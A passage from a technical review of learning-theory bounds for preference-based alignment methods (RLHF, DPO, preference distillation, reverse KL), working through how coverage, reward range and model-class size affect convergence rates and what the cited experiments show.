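
Theorem 7 concerns the reverse KL, KL(π̂‖π*), of the third method. It is of order

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + C_R · ln(N/δ) / (γ²n).

All three bounds also include factors that grow exponentially with R. A small γ makes the problem harder too, because raters then choose almost at random even when π* gives the two responses very different probabilities.

The 1/n guarantee depends on coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* points out that even with unlimited data, the DPO loss does not constrain responses that never appear in the dataset. If π* sometimes gives such a response and the candidate models assign it different probabilities, C_Π can be infinite.

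### From reward error to KL divergence

The proof of Theorem 4 starts from the bound on the squared reward error derived earlier. Let u(x,a) be the error in the centred reward of the fitted policy. The mean of u² under μ is of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and its mean under π* is at most C_Π times as large. The rest of the proof converts this into a bound on the KL divergence that keeps the 1/n rate.

Write ρ for the ratio π̂(a|x)/π*(a|x). By definition, KL(π*‖π̂) is the average of −ln ρ over responses from π*. This looks linear in the error, but its positive and negative parts nearly cancel. The average of ρ under π* is the sum of all the probabilities in π̂, which is 1. Adding ρ − 1 therefore leaves the average unchanged:

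KL(π*‖π̂) = E_π*[ρ − 1 − ln ρ].

The function ρ − 1 − ln ρ is never negative. It is zero at ρ = 1 and about ½(ln ρ)² nearby, so the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the log-ratio when ρ is close to 1.

Suppose the target policy chooses evenly between two responses, while the learned policy chooses them 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. The ratios ρ of learned to target probability are then 1.05 and 0.95. The values of −ln ρ are −0.0488 and 0.0513, and their average, 0.00125, is the divergence. The values of ρ − 1 − ln ρ are 0.0012 and 0.0013, with the same average. If the learned policy moves halfway back to an even split, the divergence falls by three quarters, to 0.0003.

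*Beyond RLHF* credits this step to a trick for estimating KL divergence from samples. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) used half the squared log-ratio as a low-variance estimate and explained how to remove its bias.

The quadratic approximation fails far from ρ = 1, because ρ grows much faster than (ln ρ)². The bound on rewards is essential there. It keeps ρ from exceeding e^(4R), so ρ − 1 − ln ρ is at most a constant times (ln ρ)². The constant is about e^(4R)/(16R²) when R is large.

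This is also why the theorem holds without pessimism. The assumption already limits how much more often the learned policy can give an overrated response than the target does. Coverage of the target is then enough, though the bound includes a factor exponential in R.

One detail remains, because the log-ratio differs from the reward error by a normalising constant:

ln ρ = u/γ − ln E_π*[exp(u/γ)].

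Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the last term, and a quadratic bound on the exponential function gives an upper bound. The square of this term is therefore also at most a constant times the mean of u² under π*. Together, these steps give a forward KL of order C_Π·ln(|Π|/δ)/(γ²n).

The interpolating policies ρ_t of the previous section, with 1/γ in place of η, offer a shorter route. The same calculus gives the exact formula

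KL(π*‖π̂) = (1/γ²) ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·Var_t(u) dt.

This means the normalising constant needs no separate treatment. Bounding ρ_t by e^(4Rt)·π* then gives the same rate, with e^(4R) instead of the published proof's e^(8R).

### Where the square root comes from

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, had already bounded the same forward KL, for a family of losses that includes those of DPO and IPO. Let ε be the amount by which the policy's expected loss exceeds the target's, c the curvature of the loss, C the coverage coefficient and R a bound on the log-ratios in the loss. Their Theorem 3.6 states that

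KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + e^R·Cε/(2c).

For small ε the square roots dominate. They appear because the proof bounds the average of ln(π*/π̂) by the square root of the average of its square. In the example with 52.5% and 47.5%, this replaces a divergence of 0.00125 with 0.05, which is 40 times as large, because squaring prevents the positive and negative logarithms from cancelling. The older proof for the KL-regularised gap also uses an inequality that discards a cancellation.

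If ε is of order 1/n, the theorem gives a rate of 1/√n, which is how *Beyond RLHF* describes it. Agarwal and colleagues put ε at the larger order 1/√n. Their theorem then gives only n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. An argument like the one for the 1/n reward error gives ε of order 1/n when the loss is curved and the target is among the candidates.

So the improvement to 1/n comes from both a sharper bound on the loss and the rewriting of the KL divergence. The rewriting also applies outside maximum likelihood. Using it in the proof of Theorem 3.6 would make the bound linear in ε for every loss in the family, including the squared loss of IPO.

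*Beyond RLHF* also criticises the earlier theorem for assuming that the fitted policy has a small excess loss instead of proving it. The theorem does assume this, but Agarwal and colleagues omit the proof because they regard it as standard.

### Does a smaller bound make a better method?

The bound for reverse KL can be much smaller than the other two. Suppose γ = 1, ln|Π| = 1,000, ln N = 100, C_Π = 50 and C_R = 10. If we ignore δ and the factors in R, the bounds are 50,000/n for preference maximum likelihood and 2,000/n for reverse KL.

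The explanation in *Beyond RLHF* depends on which responses each method uses to train the policy. The proof for distillation assumes that the policy matches the reward model's soft labels exactly on every training pair. If two policies disagree on a share ε of pairs, the probability that they agree on all n training pairs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the mismatch on new pairs is of order ln|Π|/n. But those pairs come from μ, so extending the result to responses from π* requires the factor C_Π.

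The reverse-KL policy trains on its own responses. In the proof, it matches the whole distribution proportional to exp(r̂/γ) on every training prompt, so the only remaining mismatch concerns new prompts, and no coverage factor multiplies ln|Π|. (Both arguments count exact matches within a finite list. Training never reaches an exact match in a network with continuously adjustable weights, so a version for such networks would have to tolerate small errors.)

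The abstract presents this comparison as the first theoretical explanation of why on-policy methods such as RLHF usually outperform DPO. In an on-policy method, the policy trains on its own responses, which are scored here by a fixed reward model. The claim to be first is too strong. According to Kim and colleagues, Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that the guarantee for offline DPO requires a global coverage condition, while the one for online RLHF requires only a local condition. That result also attributes the advantage to coverage.

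The comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not show that preference maximum likelihood is worse than reverse KL. A large upper bound may reflect a loose proof. Showing that preference maximum likelihood is worse would require a problem on which its actual error exceeds the upper bound for reverse KL, and the theorems do not establish such a lower bound.

The advantage also depends on the assumption that a small class of rewards contains the true reward. The policy proportional to exp(r̂/γ) is a preference maximum likelihood estimate, restricted to the policies that come from candidate rewards. With that restriction, maximum likelihood has a bound of order C_R·ln(N/δ)/(γ²n), without the ln|Π| term. The reverse KL bound includes that term because sampling directly from this policy would require summing over all possible responses, so the developer trains a second policy to copy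 it. If the reward class is as large and as hard to cover as Π, the figures in the example become 50,000/n for maximum likelihood and 51,000/n for reverse KL.

A reward model may well be easier to learn than a policy, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. That would be a good reason to prefer the reverse-KL method, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem assumes.

### Is ordinary RLHF inconsistent?

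Measured against π*, the ordinary RLHF objective is usually inconsistent, meaning that it misses the target even with unlimited data. It reaches the KL-regularised policy of the previous section instead, which is proportional to

π0(a|x)·π*(a|x)^(γη).

In general, no value of η gives π*. If the developer keeps η fixed, the policy retains the factor π0 no matter how many comparisons raters make. Letting η grow removes the penalty, but the policy then collapses onto the single response with the highest reward.

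With the entropy term, the optimal policy is instead proportional to

π0(a|x)^(1/(1+γη)) · exp( ηr̂(x,a)/(1+γη) ).

The exponent on π0 is below 1, which reduces the reference policy's influence. *Beyond RLHF* calls this effect prior smoothing. As η grows, the influence of π0 disappears and the policy approaches the normalised form of exp(r̂/γ) rather than collapsing.

The table uses the South Africa example, in which the reference policy gives the right answer 20% of the time and that answer's true reward is 2 points higher. With γ = 1, π* gives the right answer 88% of the time.

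| η | Right answer under the RLHF objective | Right answer with the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 58% |
| 3 | 99% | 76% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 84% |
| no penalty | 100% | 88% |

The RLHF objective would match π* on this prompt at η = 1.7. On a prompt where the reference policy is evenly split between two answers, it would need η = 1, so no single value of η works for both.

These conclusions depend on how the target is defined. If the developer wants the KL-regularised optimum, RLHF is consistent and approaches it at the fast rate under the conditions of the previous section, while the entropy version converges to the wrong policy. The two objectives have different limits, but the argument does not establish which limit is better.

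In Agarwal and colleagues' framework, the loss compares the policy with a base policy, and the target depends on which base policy is used. The target is the π* of *Beyond RLHF* at a suitable γ if the base policy is uniform, and the KL-regularised optimum if it is π0. They consider π0 the natural choice, and their experiment gives this some support. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise posts from TL;DR, a standard dataset, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the summaries. Under the squared loss, removing π0 made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. Under the logistic loss, both versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

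*Beyond RLHF* tests the inconsistency in a toy experiment with ten prompts, each with ten responses. The unnormalised log-probabilities of π* and π0 are independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 0.5. The number of comparisons ranges from 32 to 65,536. For each number, the paper tunes the KL penalty separately for the RLHF objective and the version with the entropy term, and measures the forward KL from π*.

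Both policies are nearly uniform. The design is meant to keep them close, but the draws are independent, so π0 carries no information about π*. The forward KL from π* is about 0.009 for π0 and about 0.0045 for a uniform policy that uses no data. If the compared responses are drawn uniformly, large-sample theory predicts the following values for the tuned methods.

| Comparisons | RLHF objective | With the entropy term |
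|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0088 | 0.0082 |
| 65,536 | 0.0070 | 0.0034 |
| unlimited | 0.0045 | 0 |

Even with unlimited data, the best setting of the RLHF objective does no better than the uniform policy. The experiment illustrates the algebra well, but its design favours the entropy term. For a real language model, the uniform policy produces random strings while π0 writes fluent text, so lasting regularization toward π0 is far less harmful and may be what the developer wants.

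### Degeneracy and reward overfitting

*Alignment as Distribution Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper by Yun, Kim and colleagues, made a broader claim. Its abstract said that the three estimators converge at rate 1/n, "naturally avoiding degeneracy and reward overfitting". The abstract of *Beyond RLHF* keeps the claim about degeneracy but drops the one about reward overfitting. The earlier abstract also said that the standard RLHF objective lacks theoretical justification and encourages deterministic solutions, while the later one says that the objective's resemblance to the reverse-KL method strongly justifies it.

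Dropping the claim was right, because preference maximum likelihood minimises the same logistic loss as DPO and can overfit in the same way. In the three-response example, π* at γ = 1 produces the responses 58%, 21% and 21% of the time. Without a bound on the rewards, the fitted policy produces response 3 either never or always, so the forward KL is infinite. Distillation and reverse KL start from a reward model with the same flaw, unless the developer regularises it.

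The theorems assume that every candidate has a bounded centred reward, which rules out infinite estimates whichever objective the developer uses. The estimate can still be poor. If the reward gap between responses 1 and 3 cannot exceed 10 points, the forward KL in the example is 1.7 when response 1 wins the single comparison and 7.1 when response 3 wins. These values are consistent with the 1/n rate because response 3 appears only about once in n comparisons, so the coverage coefficient grows in proportion to n and the theorems' error bound does not shrink as n grows.

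The claim about degeneracy holds in a narrower sense. As n grows, a policy that satisfies the theorem approaches π*, which assigns every response positive probability. At finite n, the bound on the rewards prevents degeneracy.

The bound R may have to be very loose to be realistic. If a prompt has A possible responses, the assumption keeps every probability between e^(−2R)/A and e^(2R)/A. With ten responses and R = 1, the range is 1.4% to 74%, which is reasonable. For text, A is the number of possible strings, so R must be very large to allow any policy that mostly writes sensible sentences, unless the theorem is restricted to a short list of plausible responses.

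Training can also push the policy towards whatever limit exists. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average log-ratio in each loss at the end of the summarisation experiment. It was about 73 under the logistic loss, with or without the reference policy, and below 5 under the squared loss. The logistic loss had also sharply lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, but lowered the rejected ones faster. The version without the reference policy is preference maximum likelihood without the KL penalty, so the distribution-learning view does not by itself prevent this collapse.

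### Summaries and chat

The main experiments in *Beyond RLHF* compare each new method with the most similar existing one: preference maximum likelihood with DPO, reverse KL with RLHF, and distillation with REBEL. REBEL uses squared error to fit the policy's log-ratios to differences in fitted reward. The task is again to summarise TL;DR posts, now with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table gives the percentage of model summaries it preferred and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

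| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 1.4B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 65.0 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 46.0 | 48.6 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| REBEL | 59.5 | 70.1 | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| Preference distillation | 62.5 | 75.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 |
| RLHF | 60.0 | 74.0 | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| Reverse KL | 61.5 | 74.6 | 23.9 | 15.5 |

The new method has the higher win rate in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, DPO beats preference maximum likelihood by 2 points with the larger model. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Only distillation's lead of 5.7 points over REBEL is more than twice its standard error. On the fitted reward model's scores, RLHF is ahead of reverse KL by 0.01 with both model sizes, and REBEL is ahead of distillation by 0.03 with the larger one.

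RLHF and reverse KL differ only in the entropy term. That term matters a lot in the toy experiment, but here the two methods' results are nearly identical in every column.

The large gap, at least 13 points with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, is between methods that train on fixed pairs and those that train on the policy's own responses. This agrees with the argument about coverage, but the comparison does not control for compute. On four GPUs, DPO took about 3 hours and preference maximum likelihood about 6, while the on-policy methods took about two and a half days.

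The results also fit the theorems less well than the general pattern suggests. Theorems 4 and 6 give preference maximum likelihood and distillation the same rate, and Theorem 7 gives reverse KL a better one. In the experiment, distillation beats maximum likelihood by 16 and 27 points and finishes slightly ahead of reverse KL. This is probably because the implementation of distillation follows REBEL and draws fresh responses from the current policy, whereas Theorem 6 assumes the fixed pairs in the dataset. Preference maximum likelihood probably stays much closer to the reference policy than DPO does because its implementation includes a KL penalty computed on fresh responses, which its theorem leaves out.

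A second experiment fine-tunes LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with distillation and REBEL, using an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model. It tests the hypothesis that distribution learning reduces the "alignment tax", the loss of general abilities during preference training.

| Measure | Initial model | REBEL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six academic benchmarks | 68.1 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
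| Reward model score | – | 2,610 | 2,697 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | 30.5 | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.89 | 7.79 |

Distillation gets the higher reward and does better on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chat responses with those of another model. REBEL does better than distillation on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, but the untrained model beats both. Neither method lowers the average score on the academic benchmarks, so these results don't really test the hypothesis.

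None of the language-model experiments can check the 1/n rate. Checking it requires measuring the divergence from π* at several sample sizes, and nobody knows the probabilities that an ideal summariser or chat assistant would assign. A simulation could use a known language model as π* and generate comparisons from it with the assumed formula, as the toy experiment does with a known distribution over ten responses.

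## How large are the constants hidden in these rates?

An error bound of order 1/n is of little use to a developer until the constant in front of 1/n has a value. For preference maximum likelihood, which fits a policy directly to the comparisons, the bound in *Beyond RLHF* has the form

KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ K·C·ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

C is the coverage coefficient, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and K depends on γ and on the range of the rewards. Any of these factors can make the bound useless at a realistic sample size.

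### The range of the rewards

The theorem hides K, but the proof in the appendix gives it explicitly:

K = ψ·16(2R²e^(4R) + 3)·e^(4γR)/γ², where ψ = (e^(4R) − 1 − 4R)/(16R²).

R limits how far the log-probability of any response can be from its average over the data. With γ = 1, K is about 3×10⁵ at R = 1 and 5×10¹⁰ at R = 2. If C = 1, the number of comparisons needed to bring the KL divergence below 0.1 is therefore ln(|Π|/δ) times about 3 million at R = 1 and 500 billion at R = 2. The logarithm is about 17 for a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

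The correct figures are four times as large because of the unsquared factor of ¼ mentioned earlier, which does not affect the rate.

Much of K comes from the proof technique, and three changes shrink it. The exact formula for the forward KL from the previous section bounds it by ψ/γ² times the mean squared reward error under π*, with no separate allowance for the normalising constant. The true slope of the logistic function at the largest allowed reward gap, 2γR, can replace the cruder ¼e^(−2γR). And the bound on the squared error in preference probability holds with a factor of 2 instead of 4. Together they give

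K = ψ/(γ²s²), where s is the slope of σ at 2γR.

The table uses γ = 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons that the sharper K requires for a KL of 0.1, with C = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

| R | Strongest preference allowed | Published K | Corrected K | Sharper K | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 870 | 3,500 | 28 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 88% | 3.0×10⁵ | 1.2×10⁶ | 280 | 47,000 |
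| 2 | 98% | 5.3×10¹⁰ | 2.1×10¹¹ | 150,000 | 25 million |
| 3 | 99.8% | 8.6×10¹⁵ | 3.4×10¹⁶ | 190 million | 31 billion |

At R = 1, the forward KL between two candidates cannot exceed 1.67, and the corrected bound falls below that value only after about 12 million comparisons. The sharper bound does so after about 2,800, but it still grows exponentially with R.

Many papers avoid large constants by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does. The factor for converting squared errors in probability into squared errors in reward is then at most 26, compared with about 490 million for a range of 10. But the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward, so the assumption also limits how strong preferences can be. With a range of 1, no response beats another more than 73% of the time.

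Language models need a large R even if the theorem covers only a few plausible responses. Suppose the target policy gives each token of one 50-token summary about 18% less probability than the corresponding token of another. The second summary is then 22,000 times as likely as the first, and R must be at least 5. Even the sharper K is about 6×10¹⁴ at R = 5. A smaller γ reduces K because raters then have milder preferences for the same difference in probability, but K is still about 3 billion at γ = 0.1. *Beyond RLHF* suggests that starting from a good reference policy could reduce the dependence on R, but leaves this to future work. The suggestion is reasonable because a policy that starts from fluent text only has to learn how the target differs from it.

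### When large rewards really make learning harder

An upper bound can contain an exponential factor even when learning doesn't need exponentially many comparisons. If raters compare two responses directly m times and γ = 1, the forward KL of the fitted policy averages about 1/(2m) whatever the reward gap, once m is large enough for both responses to win fairly often. A larger gap is harder to estimate, but the policy's probabilities are also less sensitive to its exact size, and the two effects cancel.

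The difficulty does arise when raters compare good responses mainly with bad ones. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 6 and 5, and raters compare each of them only with a response whose reward is 0. The good responses win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so raters' choices must reveal a difference of less than half a percentage point. Estimating the reward gap this way takes about 220 times as many comparisons as it would if raters compared the two good responses directly, where the better one wins 73% of the time. With rewards of 11 and 10, it takes about 32,000 times as many.

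Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build an algorithm around this observation. R_max is the range of the true rewards. In their online setting, raters compare new responses during training. Some earlier methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the initial model. As the policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, so the results contain less and less information about how to improve it further.

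Their algorithm, SE-POPO, instead raises the standard of the opponent in stages:

1. Choose a sampler, which is the reference policy at first, and keep it fixed for T rounds.
2. In each round, ask a rater to compare a response from the current policy with one from the sampler.
3. Refit the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that would, under their own implied rewards, often beat the sampler. The bonus encourages the policy to try responses that might be good.
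4. After T rounds, use the average of the policies from those rounds as the new sampler, and repeat the process about R_max times.

If the sampler's reward is far below that of the best response, the best response beats it almost every time. A policy that learns to win at nearly the same rate must be clearly better than the sampler. For example, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 2.2. Each stage therefore raises the sampler's reward by at least a constant amount until that reward is close to the best.

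Once the policy's response is at most 1 point better than the sampler's, a lemma limits the remaining reward shortfall to at most 20·R_max times the shortfall in win rate against the sampler. At R_max = 10 this factor is 200, whereas a bound based on the flattest part of the logistic curve would have a factor of about 22,000.

The main theorem needs order d·R_max⁷·log N/ε² samples for a regret of ε, where d is the number of features and N the number of candidate reward functions. This is the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model that grows only polynomially with R_max. But ignoring other constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only once R_max exceeds about 21, and smaller than exp(2R_max) only once it exceeds about 6.6. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general models. It applies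 to regret with a vanishing KL penalty, so it improves the constant in the slow 1/√n rate and leaves open whether a 1/n bound can also grow only polynomially with R_max.

An experiment with iterative DPO supports the explanation. Mingyu Chen and colleagues drew the second response from either the current policy or the initial model, and used a reward model in place of raters. After three rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 90% of the time, but the average reward was about −0.02 with the current policy and −2.63 with the initial model. (The printed table swaps these figures, but the text and the main results indicate that this is a slip.) Comparisons with a weak opponent provide little signal for further improvement.

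The gains from SE-POPO itself were small. On held-out prompts, its win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO (another exploration method) and 72.4% for iterative DPO. These tests used a simplified bonus and did not vary the reward range, so they provide little evidence about the polynomial dependence on R_max.

### Numerical ratings

Another way to avoid the flat parts of the logistic curve is to ask how much better one response is. At a reward gap of 10, a comparison gives only as much information about the gap as a direct measurement with a noise variance of about 22,000. A numerical rating is equally informative at every gap if its noise does not depend on the gap.

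Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings to DPO. Let g be the difference between the two responses' ratings, and let h again be the log-ratio that DPO fits, so that h/η is the policy's implied reward gap. Their ML-RDPO method minimises

−log σ(h/η) + (g − h/η)²/(2V),

where V is the variance of the noise in g. The first term is the DPO loss. The second pulls the implied gap towards the rating gap, more strongly when ratings are precise.

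They prove that the regularised gap is at most of order

√( C·min(e^(R_max)·R_max², R_max² + V)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n ),

where C has to cover every candidate policy. An additional χ² penalty reduces this requirement to coverage of the target alone. With R_max = 10 and V = 1, the minimum is 101 instead of 2.2 million, so the bound requires about 22,000 times fewer comparisons. If the ratings are very noisy, the minimum reverts to the exponential term and the method keeps a guarantee like DPO's. Viano and colleagues note that other researchers have conjectured that the exponential factor is unavoidable for a fixed dataset with comparisons alone.

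The theorem assumes that rating noise is Gaussian and independent of the rater's choice, and that ratings are correct on average. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If raters or an AI judge consistently give long answers an extra point, more data will not remove the error.

A second method, RDPO, drops the assumptions about noise. It combines the ratings with the reward in the objective, and its bound depends on the smaller of DPO's statistical error and the ratings' fixed error. The developer must choose how much weight to give the ratings, but the weight used in the theorem depends on the ratings' error, which is unknown.

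In experiments on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance dropped quickly if the ratings had a high weight but barely changed if they had a lower one. With ratings for only half of the pairs, ML-RDPO still beat DPO in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model. These results support using ratings, but they don't measure how the benefit changes with the reward range.

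### Coverage and the overfitting theorem

In their theorem on reward overfitting, Zhu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can have an arbitrarily large error at every n above 500. *Beyond RLHF* proves that the error of maximum likelihood falls as 1/n. A version of the three-response example that meets the sampling assumptions of *Beyond RLHF* shows how these seemingly conflicting results can both be true.

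The rewards are again 1, 0 and 0, so at γ = 1 the target policy gives the three responses 58%, 21% and 21% of the time. The two responses in each comparison are now drawn independently from a sampling policy μ, which gives response 3 with probability 1/n and is otherwise equally likely to give response 1 or 2. On average, about two of the n comparisons pair response 3 with a different response, however large n is.

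Suppose a candidate policy's reward for response 3 is off by e and its other rewards are right. The mean squared reward error is about e²/n under μ and about 0.21e² under the target policy. Their ratio is

C ≈ n·π*(3) = 0.21n.

The bound K·C·ln(|Π|/δ)/n is then about 0.21·K·ln(|Π|/δ), which does not depend on n, so the theorem still holds but no longer implies that the error shrinks as n grows.

The actual error does not shrink either. When n is large, response 3 wins all its comparisons in about 16% of samples and loses all of them in about 33%. Without a limit on rewards, its fitted reward in these samples is positive or negative infinity, and the forward KL is infinite. In another 14% of samples, response 3 appears in no informative comparison. Only the remaining 38% give a finite estimate.

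Limiting the rewards keeps the KL finite, but the KL still does not shrink as n grows. At R = 5 and large n, the forward KL is about 2.8 if response 3 wins all its comparisons and about 0.7 if it loses them all. As with the cap in the earlier example, the problem would be hard to detect from held-out comparisons, because the excess loss is only about 4.8/n even when response 3 wins all its comparisons.

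The conflict disappears if the distribution of comparisons stays fixed as n grows. If μ gives response 3 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every n, C stays at about 212 and the fast rate holds again. Once n is well above 1,000, the error in response 3's reward adds about 190/n to the forward KL, or 0.019 at 10,000 comparisons.

### Fitting a reward first or a policy directly

The remaining factor, ln|Π|, measures the size of the class of models that the developer fits. Fitting a reward model first can at least partly replace this factor with one that depends on the size of the reward class.

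*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. For the regularised gap, it reports an error of order √(d_R/n) for the reward-first method and ηd_P/n for DPO. It concludes that the reward-first method is better when n is small and DPO is better when n is large.

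The conclusion that the reward-first method wins at small n and DPO wins at large n is doubtful. With η = 1 and equal dimensions d, the two bounds cross at n = d, where both equal 1. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so both bounds are useless at smaller n, where the reward-first method is supposed to win. At η = 10, the crossing moves to n = 100d, which leaves a useful range. DPO's supposed advantage at large n is doubtful because, by the exact formula for the regularised gap, the reward-first method also has an error of order ηd_R/n when η is fixed and coverage is good. The slower rate applies to reward maximisation without regularisation.

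The comparison of dimensions is more convincing. Nika and colleagues show that if the goal is reward alone, DPO does best with a penalty 1/η of order √(d_P/n). Its regret is then also of order √(d_P/n), compared with √(d_R/n) for the reward-first method. By these rates, with 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same regret. Their analysis of DPO also assumes that the policy features can express every reward in the class, so the policy class is at least as rich. They expect the difference to be larger in tasks with several steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

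Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, find that learning a reward model has an advantage over DPO even when both methods start from the same d features. In their example, only k features affect the true reward. A reward model that uses at most k features has an error of order (k·log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, k·log d is about 83, so by these rates the reward model needs about a fiftieth as many comparisons. DPO cannot exploit this sparsity in the same way because its training distorts the structure of the reward.

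The k-feature estimator is hard to compute because it requires searching a huge number of feature subsets. A more practical estimator penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its bound is weaker, of order √(k·log d/n). Ignoring constants, this is smaller than DPO's d/n up to about 200,000 comparisons.

Both advantages depend on a reward class that is small but still contains the true reward. Shi and colleagues also examine what happens with unlimited data when a class is too small.

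| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the target | Result on the regularised objective |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods reach the target |
| yes | no | reward-first is at least as good |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good |
| no | no | either can be better |

In the second case, the reward-first method learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO may find a worse one. In the third, an inadequate reward model misdirects the policy, and DPO avoids this problem because it trains no separate reward model. The third case may be common. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

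Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can make its error from an unsuitable reward class vanish by weakening the penalty as n grows. This error is at most of order (1/η)·KL(π_θ‖π*), where π_θ is the best policy in the class. Their argument assumes that the KL divergence stays bounded, but it can grow in proportion to η as π* becomes more extreme. By the identity for the regularised gap, (1/η)·KL(π_θ‖π*) is exactly how far π_θ falls short of the target, so weakening the penalty removes the error only if the class contains policies with nearly the highest possible reward.

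Distillation offers a compromise. *Beyond RLHF* proves that if the policy learns from the reward model's judgements on responses from a stronger base model, the bound becomes

order (C₀·ln|Π| + C_R·ln N)/(γ²n),

where C₀ measures how well the base model's responses cover the target's, and C_R is the coverage coefficient for the reward class. With C₀ = 5 and the figures from the previous section's example (ln|Π| = 1,000, ln N = 100, C_R = 10 and γ = 1), this is 6,000/n, compared with 50,000/n for direct maximum likelihood. The developer still pays for the large policy class, but only at the better coverage.

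### Bounds computed from a fitted reward model

Most of these constants depend on things a developer cannot know, such as the true reward or its coverage. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues (2025) try to base the bound on the fitted model instead. For each comparison, they take the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the model's d parameters, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the gap. They average the outer products of these gradients into a matrix Σ̂. Its smallest eigenvalue, α̂, measures how well the data constrain the parameters in the least-constrained direction.

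For linear rewards, their bound on the typical error in a reward gap simplifies to

(b/ζ)·√( 8d·ln(2d/δ)/(α̂n) ),

where b is the largest gradient of the reward and ζ is the smallest slope of σ over all allowed rewards. This is the usual 1/√n rate for an unsquared error. For nonlinear models, the bound has additional terms for curvature and holds only when n is large enough and the parameters are suitably bounded. It improves on the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues from 2023, which leaves an error that never disappears.

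The developer can calculate α̂ but not the whole bound, because b, ζ and the curvature limits must hold for every allowed parameter setting. The slope ζ also makes the bound depend exponentially on the reward range again. This slope is about 0.00005 when the largest reward gap is 10 points.

Even in the best case, the bound is large. Since the gradient of a reward gap is at most 2b, α̂ cannot exceed 4b²/d, and ζ cannot exceed 1/4. The bound is therefore at least

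2d·√( 8·ln(2d/δ)/n ),

which grows in proportion to d, whereas the earlier large-sample estimate for linear rewards, 2√(d/n), grows only with its square root. For 84 parameters and δ = 0.05, the computed bound needs about 1.8 million comparisons to guarantee a typical error of 1 point. Large-sample theory gives that error at 336.

For large networks, the bound is usually infinite. Σ̂ has rank at most n, so α̂ is zero whenever the model has more parameters than comparisons. Symmetries in a network can also make α̂ zero at any sample size. In a transformer, for example, doubling the query weights of an attention layer and halving its key weights normally leaves every output unchanged, so no dataset can provide information about that direction in parameter space.

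The eigenvalue is more useful for choosing which comparisons to collect. Guoxi Chen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an 84-parameter reward model and artificial preferences. After 100 comparisons, the model predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Fifty more at random raised this to 77%, while fifty chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. At 150 comparisons, the error bound is at least 110 points whichever pairs the raters see, which is too loose to show that the second model was accurate.

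## How much does it help to collect new comparisons during training?

Every bound for a fixed dataset contains a coverage coefficient, because the comparisons come from a sampling policy that never changes. A developer who can get new labels during training can change the sampling policy by training a policy on one batch of comparisons, using it to generate the responses for the next batch, and repeating. This is on-policy learning, a form of online learning.

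Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives response b one time in a thousand and response a otherwise. The true reward of b is about 1 point higher and η = 7, so the target policy gives each response about half the time. Among 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, only about 20 contain both responses. The rest pair a response with itself and carry no information. The last column shows the learned policy if the estimate is off by one standard error in either direction.

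| Policy that supplies 10,000 pairs | How often it gives b | Pairs with both responses | How often the learned policy gives b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 20 | 3% to 97% |
| Learned policy, one standard error too low | 3% | 560 | 34% to 66% |
| Target policy | 50% | 5,000 | 44% to 56% |

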